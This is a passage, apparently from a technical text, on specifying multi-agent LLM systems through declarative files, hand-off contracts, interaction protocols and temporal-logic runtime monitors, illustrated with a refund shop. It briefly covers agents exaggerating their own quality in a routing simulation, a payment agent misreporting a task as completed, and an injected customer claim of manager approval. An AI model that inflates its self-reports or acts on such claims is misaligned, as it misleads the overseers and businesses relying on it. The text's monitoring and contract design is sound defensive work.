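The refund task's definition above includes no agents, so anyone who wants to run the shop's Reader, Checker and Payer also needs a system description. Several developers have proposed declarative formats for this, in which a file lists the agents, their models, prompts and tools, and the order in which they act. A separate program, the runtime, reads the file and runs the agents. The usual alternative is to write the agents as program code, where a prompt may appear between a database query and an error message.

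People can easily compare such a file with an earlier version, and a program can check it before any agent starts. The program might detect, for example, that the Payer needs an order number that no earlier step produces, but it can't determine whether the Payer should pay.

### Härer's agent schema

Härer wanted a single file to cover both the agents and the evaluation of their work. His requirements include access to commercial and open models, chains of prompts, actions that agents can carry out, and checks on the results. Earlier results must also be able to determine which prompt, action or agent comes next.

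To run a prompt, the runtime fills its placeholders with the agent's data, sends it to the model and passes the response to the agent's functions. An execution function performs an action, such as copying a file. An evaluation function then checks the result, for example by comparing the copy's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) with an expected value. An agent can also call another agent and pass it selected data. For example, a server-security agent can pass its scan results to an agent that writes audit reports.

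In the shop, the Payer's execution function would send the money and its evaluation function would look up the refund record. An evaluation function can therefore hold at least part of a success predicate. The format has no obvious place for a rule about the whole run, because each evaluation function applies only to one response and the output of the actions that follow it.

A test in the file can also be wrong. In one of Härer's examples, an agent must scan the network 10.1.1.0/24, which covers 10.1.1.0 to 10.1.1.255. The expected answer is 10.11.1.24, which is outside that range, so an accurate scan would fail the test. This is probably a typing error, but a syntax check would not catch it.

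Härer tested the schema on 10 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, four server-security tasks and four network-security tasks. Agents based on four models produced 72 results, of which 70 were correct. A small DeepSeek model made both mistakes, giving a faulty command for reading the firewall settings and an incomplete one for a system report.

These results show that the runtime can execute the files, which was Härer's only aim. They can't establish reliability, because a fairly unreliable system could pass four tasks by luck. Härer also didn't compare the schema with the same agents written as ordinary code. The prototype and full results are in a public repository.

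### Open Agent Specification

*Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general format from Oracle. Its components include agents, model settings, tools and whole workflows. Each component has a type and an identifier, so several workflows can refer to the same agent without repeating its definition.

A workflow, or flow, is a graph of nodes that may contain branches and loops. One type of node sends a single prompt to a model, another runs a conversation with an agent, and others call a tool or choose a branch. Control-flow edges determine which node runs next, and data-flow edges connect the output of one node to the input of another. These edges can follow different routes. In the shop, control passes from the Checker to the Payer, but the Payer's order number may come directly from the Reader. If several nodes supply the same input,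 the receiving node uses the value from the one that ran most recently.

Every input and output has a name and a type, so a program can check the connections before a run. But Oracle's *Agent Spec specification (version 26.1.2)* allows a number to be used as a true-or-false value, with 0 meaning false and any other number meaning true. If someone accidentally connects the refund sum to a field called `approved`, the types are compatible, and a refund of 80 euros is treated as an approval.

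Developers can build a flow with Oracle's Python library and save it as JSON or YAML, another plain-text format. Oracle's own runtime, WayFlow, reads the file directly. Other frameworks need an adapter, which translates each component into the framework's nearest equivalent. For security, the file contains no executable code. It describes the payment tool's name, inputs and outputs, so a second team also needs the program that sends the money.

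By June 2026 the format had reached version 26.1.2. Oracle's *Changelog* lists adapters for LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, and more recently for OpenAI's and Microsoft's agent frameworks. It is unclear how many people use them. SourcePulse's *agent-spec by oracle*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, showed 315 GitHub stars in May 2026, but stars are bookmarks and don't measure use.

### PayPal's workflow language

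*A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes a language developed at PayPal in which a workflow is a pipeline, or sequence of steps. The grammar has nine kinds of step, including `setValue` to store a value, `forEach` to repeat a pipeline for every item in a list, and `when` to choose between two pipelines.

The pipeline can also use a `function` step, which always calls a particular function, or a `toolRequest` step, which lets a model choose from a set of tools. The shop should look up the refund record with `function`, because a model that controls the lookup may skip it.

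Developers write pipelines in a programming language, and a compiler turns them into JSON that runtimes in Java, Python or Go can execute. The compiler checks for undefined variables, unreachable steps and circular dependencies. A running system can load a new pipeline without restarting, so the manager could change a refund rule within minutes. Two refunds on the same day might then go through different versions of the pipeline, and an auditor would need to know which version handled each.

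Daunis also defines the meaning of two steps mathematically. If σ is the current set of stored values, `setValue(v, e)` changes it to

σ[*v* ↦ eval(*e*, σ)],

which is the same set except that *v* now has the value of *e*. A `when` step evaluates its condition in σ and continues with the matching pipeline. According to Daunis, these rules ensure deterministic execution. That is true of the two steps, but in a `toolRequest` step the next action depends on a model's reply, which σ doesn't determine.

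Other formulas in the paper are less useful. One limits the number of steps to the number of tools multiplied by the logarithm of the number of goals. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so an agent with a single goal could never take a step. Another formula checks each action against the agent's declared goals, but none of the nine kinds of step declares a goal, and Daunis doesn't explain how to measure an action's contribution to one.

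#### How much shorter are the files?

According to the paper's abstract, complex workflows need fewer than 50 lines in the new language, compared with more than 500 in ordinary code. The evaluation section gives 220 lines against 850, a reduction of 74%, while the abstract's figures imply 90% or more. The two sections may describe different workflows, though both include product search and shopping carts.

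Daunis compared the two implementations on 1,000 customer sessions with the same model and tools. The new version succeeded in 89% of tasks, up from 78%, and took 6.4 steps on average instead of 9.2. Development took 16 hours instead of 48. These results are encouraging, but Daunis tested only one implementation of each kind. For one example session, Daunis attributes the saved steps mainly to running operations in parallel and choosing better paths, which a well-designed conventional program could also do.

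Daunis calls the evaluation preliminary and notes that it included no other declarative system. It is also unclear how much PayPal itself uses the system. The paper describes it as handling millions of interactions a day, but elsewhere describes a three-month preliminary test that handled millions in total. The paper gives no link to the code, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

### The refund pipeline as a file

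In Agent Spec, the refund pipeline looks roughly like this:

```yaml
component_type: Flow
name: refunds
start_node: {$component_ref: start}
nodes:
  - {component_type: StartNode, id: start}
  - component_type: AgentNode
    id: read
    agent:
      component_type: Agent
      name: Reader
      system_prompt: Extract the order number and complaint from {{message}}.
  - component_type: AgentNode
    id: check
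    agent:
      component_type: Agent
      name: Checker
      system_prompt: Apply the refund policy to order {{order}}.
      tools:
        - {component_type: ServerTool, name: read_refund_record}
  - component_type: AgentNode
    id: pay
    agent:
      component_type: Agent
      name: Payer
      system_prompt: Pay {{sum}} euros for order {{order}}.
      tools:
        - component_type: ServerTool
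          name: send_payment
          requires_confirmation: true
  - {component_type: EndNode, id: end}
control_flow_connections:
  - {from_node: {$component_ref: start}, to_node: {$component_ref: read}}
  - {from_node: {$component_ref: read}, to_node: {$component_ref: check}}
  - {from_node: {$component_ref: check}, to_node: {$component_ref: pay}}
  - {from_node: {$component_ref: pay}, to_node: {$component_ref: end}}
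```

(A complete file would also need the model settings, the lists of inputs and outputs, and the data-flow edges.)

With the complete file and the tools' code, another team could set up the same three agents in the same order, but they couldn't tell from the file whether a run had succeeded. A run that refunds 500 euros for an 80-euro lamp reaches the `end` node just as a correct one does. The prompts describe the task in ordinary prose, and "apply the refund policy" is no clearer there than in the manager's original request.

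The approval rule is awkward to write. The setting `requires_confirmation` is either true or false, so this flow requires approval before every payment. To require it only for payments above 100 euros, the flow needs a branch. Agent Spec's branching node compares its input with a list of values, so it can match "yes" or "no" but can't test whether a sum exceeds 100. A tool has to do that comparison, and its code is outside the file.

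It is also unclear who gives the approval. Oracle says runtimes should get it from a "user/operator", and in a customer-service system the user may well be the customer.

The Checker has a tool for reading the refund record to prevent second refunds, but nothing makes it use the tool. A separate node that always reads the record before the payment would be safer. The file would then describe a sensible procedure, but it still wouldn't state the property that the procedure is meant to guarantee, which is that no refund is paid twice. Two simultaneous runs could both follow the procedure and both pay.

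The file also determines what the agents can see, which may be more than the manager expects. Agents in a flow share one conversation, so the Payer can see the customer's original message, including a claim such as "the manager has already approved 500 euros". Oracle warns developers not to rely on sub-agents to keep information separate.

### Where the success test goes

Oracle keeps tests of success in a separate Python extension, *Open Agent Specification Evaluation (Agent Spec Eval)*, which defines datasets of cases, metrics that each measure one property, and evaluators that apply the metrics to the datasets. The shop could collect old messages with the correct refund for each and write a metric that compares the correct refunds with the actual payments. This separation lets the shop judge different systems by the same test, but a team that receives only the flow file doesn't get the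 test.

The extension also has a setting for what happens when a metric can't produce a score, perhaps because the model that judges the answers is unavailable. The evaluation can stop, record a zero or leave the score blank. The choice between a zero and a blank matters for the same reason as the shop's rule for unfinished runs.

GitLab and Salesforce make a similar division. In GitLab's *Custom flow YAML schema*, a flow receives a goal when it starts. GitLab's *Flow Registry Framework v1* treats this goal as plain text, so "pay what is due" would be a valid goal. Salesforce's *agent test run-eval (Beta)* uses separate test files, which can check whether an agent called a particular action or whether a number has the right value.

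Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents on different systems exchange messages, defines an object called a task. In the versions published in 2025, a task contains an identifier, a status such as "working", "completed" or "failed", the message history and any outputs. The goal arrives in an ordinary message, and the task has no field for a success test. The agent that does the work also reports the status, so a Payer that sends the wrong sum can truthfully report that it has finished and mark the task "completed".

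### Does one file behave the same on two runtimes?

Amini and colleagues tested this by running the same Agent Spec files on four runtimes. The tasks were simulated customer service in a shop, factual questions the agent could research on the web, and questions that required a database query. The table shows the results for a single agent with tools.

| Runtime | Customer service, average success (GPT-4.1) | Customer service, all four attempts succeeded (GPT-4.1) | Factual questions (GPT-4.1 mini) | Factual questions (Llama 3.3 70B) | Database queries (GPT-4.1) |
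|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WayFlow | 64.7% | 43.0% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 54.1% |
| LangGraph | 71.5% | 51.8% | 75.5% | 77.6% | 53.7% |
| AutoGen | 73.5% | 52.6% | 67.9% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| CrewAI | 62.5% | 38.6% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 54.3% |

The scores support the claim that all four runtimes can run the same agent, but not Amini and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the tests confirm consistent behaviour. On factual questions with Llama, the best and worst runtimes were 27 points apart. The ranking also changed with the task, since CrewAI did best on factual questions and worst on customer service, and AutoGen did the reverse.

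Chance can't easily explain the larger gaps. The customer-service percentages are consistent with 114 tasks with four attempts each. If those attempts were independent, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3 points, much less than the 11-point gap between AutoGen and CrewAI. The 2-point gap between LangGraph and AutoGen could easily be chance. On database queries, the scores differed by at most 0.6 points, or about nine of the 1,534 questions. Amini and colleagues expected a smaller gap there because a query takes only a few steps.

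They trace the differences in customer service mainly to the prompts. Each framework wraps the agent's prompt in its own instructions and asks the model to use tools in its own way, so the models received different text even though the file was the same. On factual questions, AutoGen also could not call tools with models that lack built-in support for it, which hurt its results with Llama. These are harness effects like those in the earlier experiments on agent set-ups, but here they appeared despite a format intended to make agents portable.

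AutoGen and CrewAI could not run the flows, so the refund pipeline above would have worked on only two of the four runtimes. On those two, a flow for factual questions scored 88.1% with WayFlow and 85.3% with LangGraph, and a flow for database queries scored 55.5% and 55.9%. These scores are closer, but neither flow was a team of agents with separate roles, so the tests don't show how well a multi-agent system transfers between runtimes. Oracle, which develops both the format and WayFlow, ran all the experiments.

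Amini and colleagues compare Agent Spec with ONNX, a format for moving neural networks between frameworks. The comparison makes Agent Spec look slightly more reproducible than it is. An ONNX file contains the network's operations and usually its learned weights, so two programs that run it should produce nearly the same result. An Agent Spec file names a model that somebody else may host and describes tools whose code is elsewhere. Oracle also leaves several choices to the runtime, including how to pause for human approval and what to do when two tools have the same name. Two runtimes can therefore follow the specification and still behave differently. Oracle accepts this in practice, since it promotes a link with Opik, a tool for tracing agents, partly for inspecting differences in behaviour, speed and cost between runtimes.

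Some of these differences could cost the shop money. An Agent Spec file can include a retry policy for tools that call an outside service, and since version 26.1.2 the LangGraph adapter has followed it when a connection fails. If a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, a runtime that follows the policy sends the payment again, so the shop may pay the customer twice. With the same file, a runtime that ignores the policy would send the payment only once. The shop can avoid double payments by turning off retries for payments, or by giving each payment a number that the bank will accept only once.

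## How can the hand-offs between agents be specified?

Suppose a customer returns a lamp that cost 90 euros. The Reader takes the price from a system that stores money in cents and reports `9000`. The Checker allows a full refund and copies the number, and the Payer, which works in euros, sends 9,000 euros. An Agent Spec file could connect these outputs and inputs, and a type check would find no error because 9000 is a valid number.

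(The approval limit would probably stop this payment by accident, since 9,000 is more than 100. It would not stop a refund of 80 cents for a missing screw, which would go out as 80 euros without any human seeing it.)

The mistake happens at a hand-off, the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. A contract specifies what must be true of the information passed. An interaction protocol specifies which agent may send which message, with what content, and after which other messages. The two catch different mistakes, and the shop probably needs both.

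### Contracts that fit together

In a chain of agents, each agent's postcondition (what it guarantees) has to imply the next agent's precondition (what that agent assumes). Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, trace this rule to Hoare's work of 1969 and Meyer's Design by Contract. For the lamp, the two conditions are:

- The Reader guarantees that the amount is a positive whole number of cents.
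- The Payer assumes that the amount is a positive number of euros.

The first condition doesn't imply the second, which anyone can see by comparing the two contracts before either agent runs. The harness can also check the unit during a run. If every amount includes a unit, and the harness calls the payment tool only when that unit is "EUR", a hand-off with any other unit fails before any money moves.

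This check relies on the label, so if the Reader writes "EUR" beside 9000, the message passes. A stronger precondition compares the amount with the order record. A refund can't exceed the price of the order, so this precondition would reject a refund of 9000 on an order priced at 90.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to this kind of mistake in 1999. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* reports the preliminary finding that one team used English units and the other metric units for a key operation. An interface specification existed, but NASA (2009) notes that neither the programmers nor the testers properly used it to make sure the software was compatible. Specifying the unit helps only if someone, or preferably a program, checks the software against the specification.

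#### The rule in symbols

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) treats an assumption *A* and a guarantee *G* as sets of possible runs, namely the runs in which each of them holds. Two contracts combine into one with

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂) and *G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂.

The combined guarantee is that both agents' guarantees hold. If the Reader's guarantee implies the Payer's assumption, the combined assumption *A* includes every run in which the Reader's assumption holds. When the Reader keeps its guarantee in such a run, both assumptions hold, so the run is in *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂. When the Reader breaks its guarantee, the run is in ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂). Both sets are part of *A*, so the rest of the shop has to supply only what the Reader assumes, and the Reader supplies what the Payer assumes.

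The same notation shows when one agent can replace another. The new agent must assume no more than the old one and guarantee at least as much. A newer Reader that also understands Dutch can safely replace the old one, but one that needs the order number in the subject line cannot, however accurate it is.

The paper also defines a quotient, which takes the contract for the whole job and one agent's contract and gives the least demanding contract the other agents can have. For example, if the shop must pay the correct sum, and the Payer pays exactly the sum in euros it receives, the other agents must hand the Payer the correct sum in euros.

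#### Agents that usually keep their contracts

All this assumes that agents keep their guarantees, but language models do so only most of the time. If the Reader, Checker and Payer each succeed in 95% of cases, and their failures are independent, all three succeed in about 86% of cases (0.95³).

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption of independence on 18,000 two-agent missions, with a program rather than a model as the judge. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which either failed. The shop might add a second copy of the Checker to catch the first one's mistakes. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. With a 90% overlap, both are wrong in about 4.7%, so the second copy catches almost none of the first one's mistakes. Using two different models reduced the overlap, but choosing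 them from different vendors made no significant further difference.

(In a chain where every agent must succeed, the overlap actually helps, because the failures fall on the same cases.)

### How often well-formed messages are wrong

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, used 300 invented restaurant orders to test whether models' structured outputs were correct in meaning as well as form. Four open models had to turn each order into a structured object or, if the kitchen could not safely fill the order, reject it or ask a question. When the provider enforced the schema, every output matched it. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got the meaning right in 81.3% of cases, Qwen3-30B in 30.7% and Gemma-2-2B in 2.0%.

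One customer asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and Qwen3 ordered two with avocado. In 41.7% of all orders, Gemma accepted when it should have refused or asked a question. For instance, it sold satay noodles to someone with a peanut allergy.

Li's test is strict enough to count an order as wrong if it leaves out a default size. The models tested are also much weaker than the best available, so the percentages are little evidence of how today's best agents would perform. But enforcing the schema made no significant difference to the best model's accuracy, which was 83.0% when the prompt only described the format. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) reports similar mistakes in simulated office work, where some agents created a new record after failing to update an existing one. In the shop, that mistake could leave two refund entries for one order.

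### Proposals for agent contracts

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, give a very simple definition of a contract:

*C* = (name, *I*, *O*),

where *I* is the set of required inputs and *O* the set of required outputs. The Payer's contract might require a refund decision and promise a payment confirmation. Their system, SEMAP, adds messages with a fixed structure and a series of stages, such as "implementing" and "reviewing", in which the result of a check determines the next stage.

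The evaluation compared SEMAP with a team of agents built in MetaGPT. GPT-4o read the runs and counted failures in the three categories of MAST, a failure taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues.

| Task | Failures with GPT-4.1 nano, baseline → SEMAP | Failures with DeepSeek-V3, baseline → SEMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions (HumanEval) | 256 → 92 | 112 → 34 |
| Whole programs (ProgramDev) | 103 → 90 | 67 → 29 |
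| Finding vulnerabilities in C/C++ | 78 → 56 | 48 → 44 |
| Finding vulnerabilities in Python | 38 → 20 | 55 → 46 |

The count fell in all eight comparisons, but SEMAP introduced contracts, structured messages and stages together, and Mao and colleagues leave separating their effects to future work. They also report how many failures a model identified, not how many tasks the agents solved. Their contracts require only that an input exists, so the Payer's contract would accept a refund decision of `9000`.

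*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a fuller contract for each hand-off. The sender must divide what it knows into verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known gaps in the evidence. One named agent or person owns any decision that changes something, and the control software, not the sender, determines which actions the receiver may take. If a customer writes that the manager has already approved 500 euros, the claim would reach the Payer as a hypothesis and would not give it permission to pay, however confidently the claim was worded.

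A contract can also accurately pass on a requirement that was wrong to begin with. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a list of requirements that a program could check, and traced the remaining unsafe decisions to the step where a model extracts those requirements from the user's request.

#### VeriMAP: checks from the planner

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a language model writes the contracts between agents. This model, the planner, splits the task into subtasks, names every input and output, and attaches checks to each subtask. Each check is either a short Python program or instructions for a verifier model. If any check fails, the agent tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner makes a new plan.

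One example is a mathematics problem that asks for a value of *x* that never solves an equation, whatever the value of another number *a*. An agent found two candidates, 2 and −2, but −2 is wrong because it solves the equation for every *a*. A general verifier accepted −2, and a Python check on the next step caught the error.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with single agents that had the same tools, a team with a planner but no checks (MAP), and a team with a planner and a verifier that judged each result against the subtask's instructions (MAP-V). VeriMAP, MAP and MAP-V all used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o mini for the subtasks.

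| Method | Questions about news (MultiHopRAG) | Short functions (HumanEval) | Harder programs (BigCodeBench-Hard) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (Olympiads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GPT-4o mini | 61.2% | 81.1% | 27.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| MAP | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| MAP-V | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
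| VeriMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |

The comparison with MAP-V is the most useful, because the main difference between the two systems is that VeriMAP's planner writes specific checks. These checks seem to help a lot on hard programming tasks and competition problems, but hardly at all on questions about news, where most checks were in prose. VeriMAP's advantage over a single GPT-4.1 agent is smaller, at three of the 74 hard programming tasks and 0.4 points on competition problems.

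Megagon Labs, where most of the VeriMAP team works, says on its web page *Why Agent Coordination Fails and How VERIMAP Improves Reliability* that VeriMAP outperforms the baselines on all benchmarks. This is true with GPT-4.1 as the planner, but not with the other two planners in the paper. With Claude Sonnet 4, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the news questions correctly, compared with 84.4% for Claude alone. With o3, it solved 89.0% of the HumanEval problems, while o3 alone solved 95.5%.

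The checks also passed many wrong answers. On the competition problems, the rate of false passes was 55.4%, apparently as a share of all tasks, and only 41.2% of the final answers were correct. So nearly every wrong final answer had passed its checks, partly because VeriMAP sends rejected answers back for another attempt. On HumanEval, false alarms were more common, at 18.6% of cases, compared with 2.1% for false passes. A planner that doesn't know the answer can check an answer's form and some of its properties, but often can't check whether it is right. The shop can check this more easily, because the order record gives the price.

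#### Delegation contracts

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) uses a delegation contract to specify hand-offs between agents, which may belong to different companies. The contract states an objective, success criteria, a deadline, a budget, safety constraints and how many times the receiving agent may pass the work on. In one example, an agent must summarize a quarterly report in at most 300 words, include the revenue figures, and spend no more than 6,000 tokens or 5 cents.

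The contract also specifies what happens when the receiver breaks it. Under "fail closed", the sender's software rejects the result but keeps a copy, so a summary that took 8,200 tokens comes back with an error attached. Under "fail open", the software accepts the result and logs the violation.

These contracts are easier to audit than to enforce. The sender checks only the deadline and the budget, and only after the result arrives. That is fine if the task is to write a summary, but too late if it is to make a payment. The success criteria are free text that no program can evaluate, and the software doesn't enforce the limit on further delegation. A receiver can also misreport how many tokens it used. Prakash acknowledges all of these limitations.

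His experiments in the same paper test a different idea, how to choose the receiver. In a simulation where some agents exaggerated their quality, choosing the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for a random choice. A small test with Claude models gave a result in the same direction. These results are a good reason not to trust an agent's description of itself, but they don't show whether delegation contracts improve the work.

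### Protocols built on information

A contract covers what passes between two agents, but it doesn't easily cover a conversation among several. The older agent languages, KQML from the 1990s and FIPA-ACL from the early 2000s, concentrated on the meaning of single messages, labelling each with the kind of act it performs, such as informing or requesting. An agent that makes payments can tell from such a label that it has received a request, but not whether it is too early to pay.

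One obvious solution is to fix the sequence of messages. BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, instead states what information each message needs and what information it creates. A small refund protocol could look like this:

```
Refund {
  roles Reader, Checker, Payer, Bank
  parameters out order key, out sum, out payment

  Reader -> Checker: Claim[out order key, out complaint]
  Checker -> Payer: Decision[in order key, in complaint, out sum]
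  Payer -> Bank: Pay[in order key, in sum, out payment]
}
```

An agent may send a message only if it already knows every value marked `in` and doesn't yet know any value marked `out`. Sending the message creates the `out` values. The sender also must not know any value marked `nil`, but sending the message doesn't create those. The value marked `key`, here the order number, identifies the case.

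The Payer can't pay before the Checker has decided, because it doesn't yet have `sum`. It also can't pay twice for one order, because after the first message it already has `payment`. The second rule holds only if the shop has one Payer and that Payer keeps its memory of earlier runs, since each agent checks the rule against its own memory.

*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) explains that the lines of the protocol can appear in any order without changing its meaning. Messages may also arrive in any order. If the Payer also needed the manager's approval, that approval could arrive before or after the Checker's decision, and the Payer would wait until it knew both. *Kiko* (2026) calls this dependence on information "causality" and adds an "integrity" rule, which forbids messages about the same case from giving conflicting values.

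#### Errors that show before any agent exists

BSPL makes designers spell out every message, and *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) compares it to assembly language, the low-level code beneath ordinary programs. Singh, Christie and Chopra (2026), in *Langshaw*, present a higher-level language that a compiler can translate into BSPL. A Langshaw protocol lists actions instead of messages and has three special kinds of rule:

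- *Sayso* gives a role the right to set a value. If the Checker alone has sayso over the sum, the Payer can't change it. Several roles can share this right in order of priority.
- *Nono* means that two actions exclude each other, such as paying a claim and rejecting it.
- *Nogo* means that one action blocks another from then on, though the blocked action may come first.

A program can check such a protocol before anyone writes an agent. It builds a tree of possible next actions, merging branches that differ only in the order of actions where that order doesn't matter, and looks for two kinds of fault.

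One possible problem is a conflict between agents. In Singh and colleagues' purchase protocol, a buyer may accept or reject an offer but not both. If the designer leaves out that rule, the buyer can accept, the seller can tell the shipper to deliver, and the buyer can then reject the offer just as the shipper delivers. Each agent has followed the rules it can see, but the protocol forbids the combined result.

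The other is a run that can never finish, either because no agent has the right to set a value that an agent needs or because two agents each wait for information from the other. In the shop, the Payer might wait for a case number that the Checker assigns only after payment.

Singh and colleagues tested 13 small protocols, including one for refunds, and each check took less than a second on a laptop. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a different method, in which a designer writes one protocol for the whole group and a program derives each agent's part from it. This derivation rules out deadlock, where agents wait for one another forever.

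None of these checks would catch the 9,000 euros. A protocol treats the sum as a value that one agent sets and another uses, whatever its unit or size. Langshaw's grammar doesn't compare values, so the 100-euro limit also has to go into a contract or the agents' code.

### From a protocol to running agents

*Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) applies Langshaw to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a Google-led industry protocol that lets a shopper's agent buy things from a merchant. UCP is described through data schemas, prose and examples of web traffic.

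Christie and colleagues rewrote the checkout as a Langshaw protocol with two roles, the shopper's platform and the business. The platform creates a checkout, the business confirms it or reports a failure, and the platform then completes or cancels it. They built the agents with Peach, a toolkit whose adapter works out which actions the protocol currently allows. The agent picks one and fills in the values. They then added a proxy that translates the actions into ordinary web requests, and the platform agent completed purchases on Google's sample server.

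Writing a formal specification of UCP exposed several assumptions in the protocol. One is that the platform waits for a reply before it sends the next request. If the platform changes an order and completes it without waiting, and the network delays the change, the merchant may process the old order.

Retries are another weak point. UCP attaches a number to each request so that the server can recognize duplicates, but Google's sample code generates a new random number each time it sends a request. The server can therefore recognize a request that the network delivers twice, but not one that an agent sends again after getting no reply. For the same reason, a payment number protects the shop only if the Payer reuses that number when retrying.

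The rewritten protocol has a gap of its own, though the formal version makes it easy to find. As printed, a checkout finishes when it is completed or has failed, but it can no longer fail once the business has confirmed it. If the customer then cancels, the checkout never counts as finished unless the platform completes it anyway.

The platform agent took 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. This comparison somewhat overstates Strabo's advantage, because the proxy needs another 163 lines and the adapter handles much of the work. Christie and colleagues covered only the checkout and describe their test as a feasibility demonstration. They mention that a language model could in principle choose the actions, but *Strabo* doesn't show how well one would do it.

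### Do strict interfaces cost too much flexibility?

People use language models partly because the models can handle requests nobody planned for. If the Reader may pass on only an order number and a category, it can't mention that the customer is moving house on Friday. Even Xu and colleagues, whose planner controls every hand-off, concede that a looser group chat may suit creative or open-ended tasks better.

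Singh and colleagues would agree with part of this complaint, since they argue that many earlier protocol languages constrain agents too much. Langshaw therefore specifies who may decide what, and which actions conflict, without fixing a sequence. Christie and colleagues' adapter offers an agent every action that is currently possible, and the agent may choose among them for any reason. The values can also be free text. For example, the Reader could add a `note` of any length, and the Checker could read it without the Payer ever treating it as an amount.

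This addresses the complaint about order better than the complaint about surprises. If a customer wants a different lamp instead of a refund, and the protocol has no action for an exchange, none of the permitted actions will help. The agents need a fallback, such as handing the case to the manager.

Corrections are awkward too, because a value in Langshaw can't change once an agent has set it. This lets every agent rely on what it has read, but a shopper's agent that wants to correct an order must cancel the checkout and start again, and an observer can't tell this from a real cancellation. Christie and colleagues' longer version of the protocol solves this by numbering each change, but it requires more actions. It seems sensible for the shop to be strict about the order number, sum, currency and approval, where a misunderstanding costs money, and to leave the rest of the conversation in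 ordinary language.

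## How can rules about a whole run be stated in logic and checked?

Contracts and protocols govern what passes between agents, while a rule in temporal logic, such as "no payment before a check", can cover a whole run. Amir Pnueli proposed this logic for reasoning about computer programs in 1977, and researchers have recently applied it to language-model agents. Their tools can check a rule exactly, but most tests have used single agents.

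### Two refund rules in symbols

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of steps. At each step, a simple statement such as *pay* ("this step is a payment") is either true or false. The usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine such statements, and four operators refer to time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *p* | There is a next step, and *p* is true at it. |
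| F *p* | *p* is true now or at some later step. |
| G *p* | *p* is true now and at every later step. |
| *p* U *q* | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every step until then. |

The first refund rule is that no payment may come before a check:

(¬*pay* U *check*) ∨ G ¬*pay*.

In words, either no payment happens until a check has happened, or no payment ever happens. The second half is necessary because U requires the check to happen at some point. Without that half, a run in which the Reader recognizes an advertisement and closes the case would break the rule, even though nobody paid anything.

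The second rule is that no order gets a second payment:

G(*pay* → ¬X F *pay*).

The rule that no payment may follow an earlier one is easy to get slightly wrong. G(*pay* → G ¬*pay*) forbids even the first payment, because G includes the present step. G(*pay* → X G ¬*pay*) works in the original LTL, which describes runs that never end. On a finite trace, X requires a next step, so a run that correctly ends with its only payment would count as a violation.

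### The rules as an automaton

A program can translate any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one event at a time. An automaton for both refund rules needs only four states. Each row of the table lists a current state and the state that follows each event.

| Current state | After *read* | After *check* | After *pay* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Unchecked | Checked | Violated |
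| Checked | Checked | Checked | Paid |
| Paid | Paid | Paid | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

On the trace "read, check, pay, pay", the automaton starts in *unchecked* and stays there after the read. The check moves it to *checked*, and the first payment moves it to *paid*. The second payment, at the fourth step, moves it to *violated*.

Each of these calls would be fine at some point in a correct run, so a guard that checks each call separately can't detect the mistake. The automaton detects it by storing a single state, however long the run is.

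The result depends on what counts as an event. If *pay* means a confirmed payment, the automaton stays in *checked* when a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, and the Payer can pay again. If *pay* means any payment call, the Payer can't retry a payment that failed. A check that ends in "no refund due" should not move the automaton to *checked*. A run that handles several orders needs one automaton for each order.

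The automaton also resets at the start of each run, so the harness should first read the refund record and start the automaton in the *paid* state if the order already has an entry.

### What must never happen and what must happen

Both refund rules are safety properties. Once a run breaks one, nothing later can undo the violation, so a monitor can block the call that would break the rule.

A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. For example, every customer message should eventually get a reply:

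G(*message* → F *reply*).

While a run continues, nobody can show that it has broken a rule requiring a reply, because the reply may still come. A monitor has no single step to block, and blocking can't make a language model write a reply. ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, therefore keeps such a rule pending during the run. When the session is about to end, it reminds the agent of anything outstanding, and the rule fails if the agent still doesn't act.

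A deadline turns this liveness property into a safety property. If the customer must get a reply within 30 actions, a trace violates the rule as soon as 30 actions pass without one. ContrAgent can also require the agent's next action to be a particular tool call, and it then rejects every other call.

### Before the run or during it

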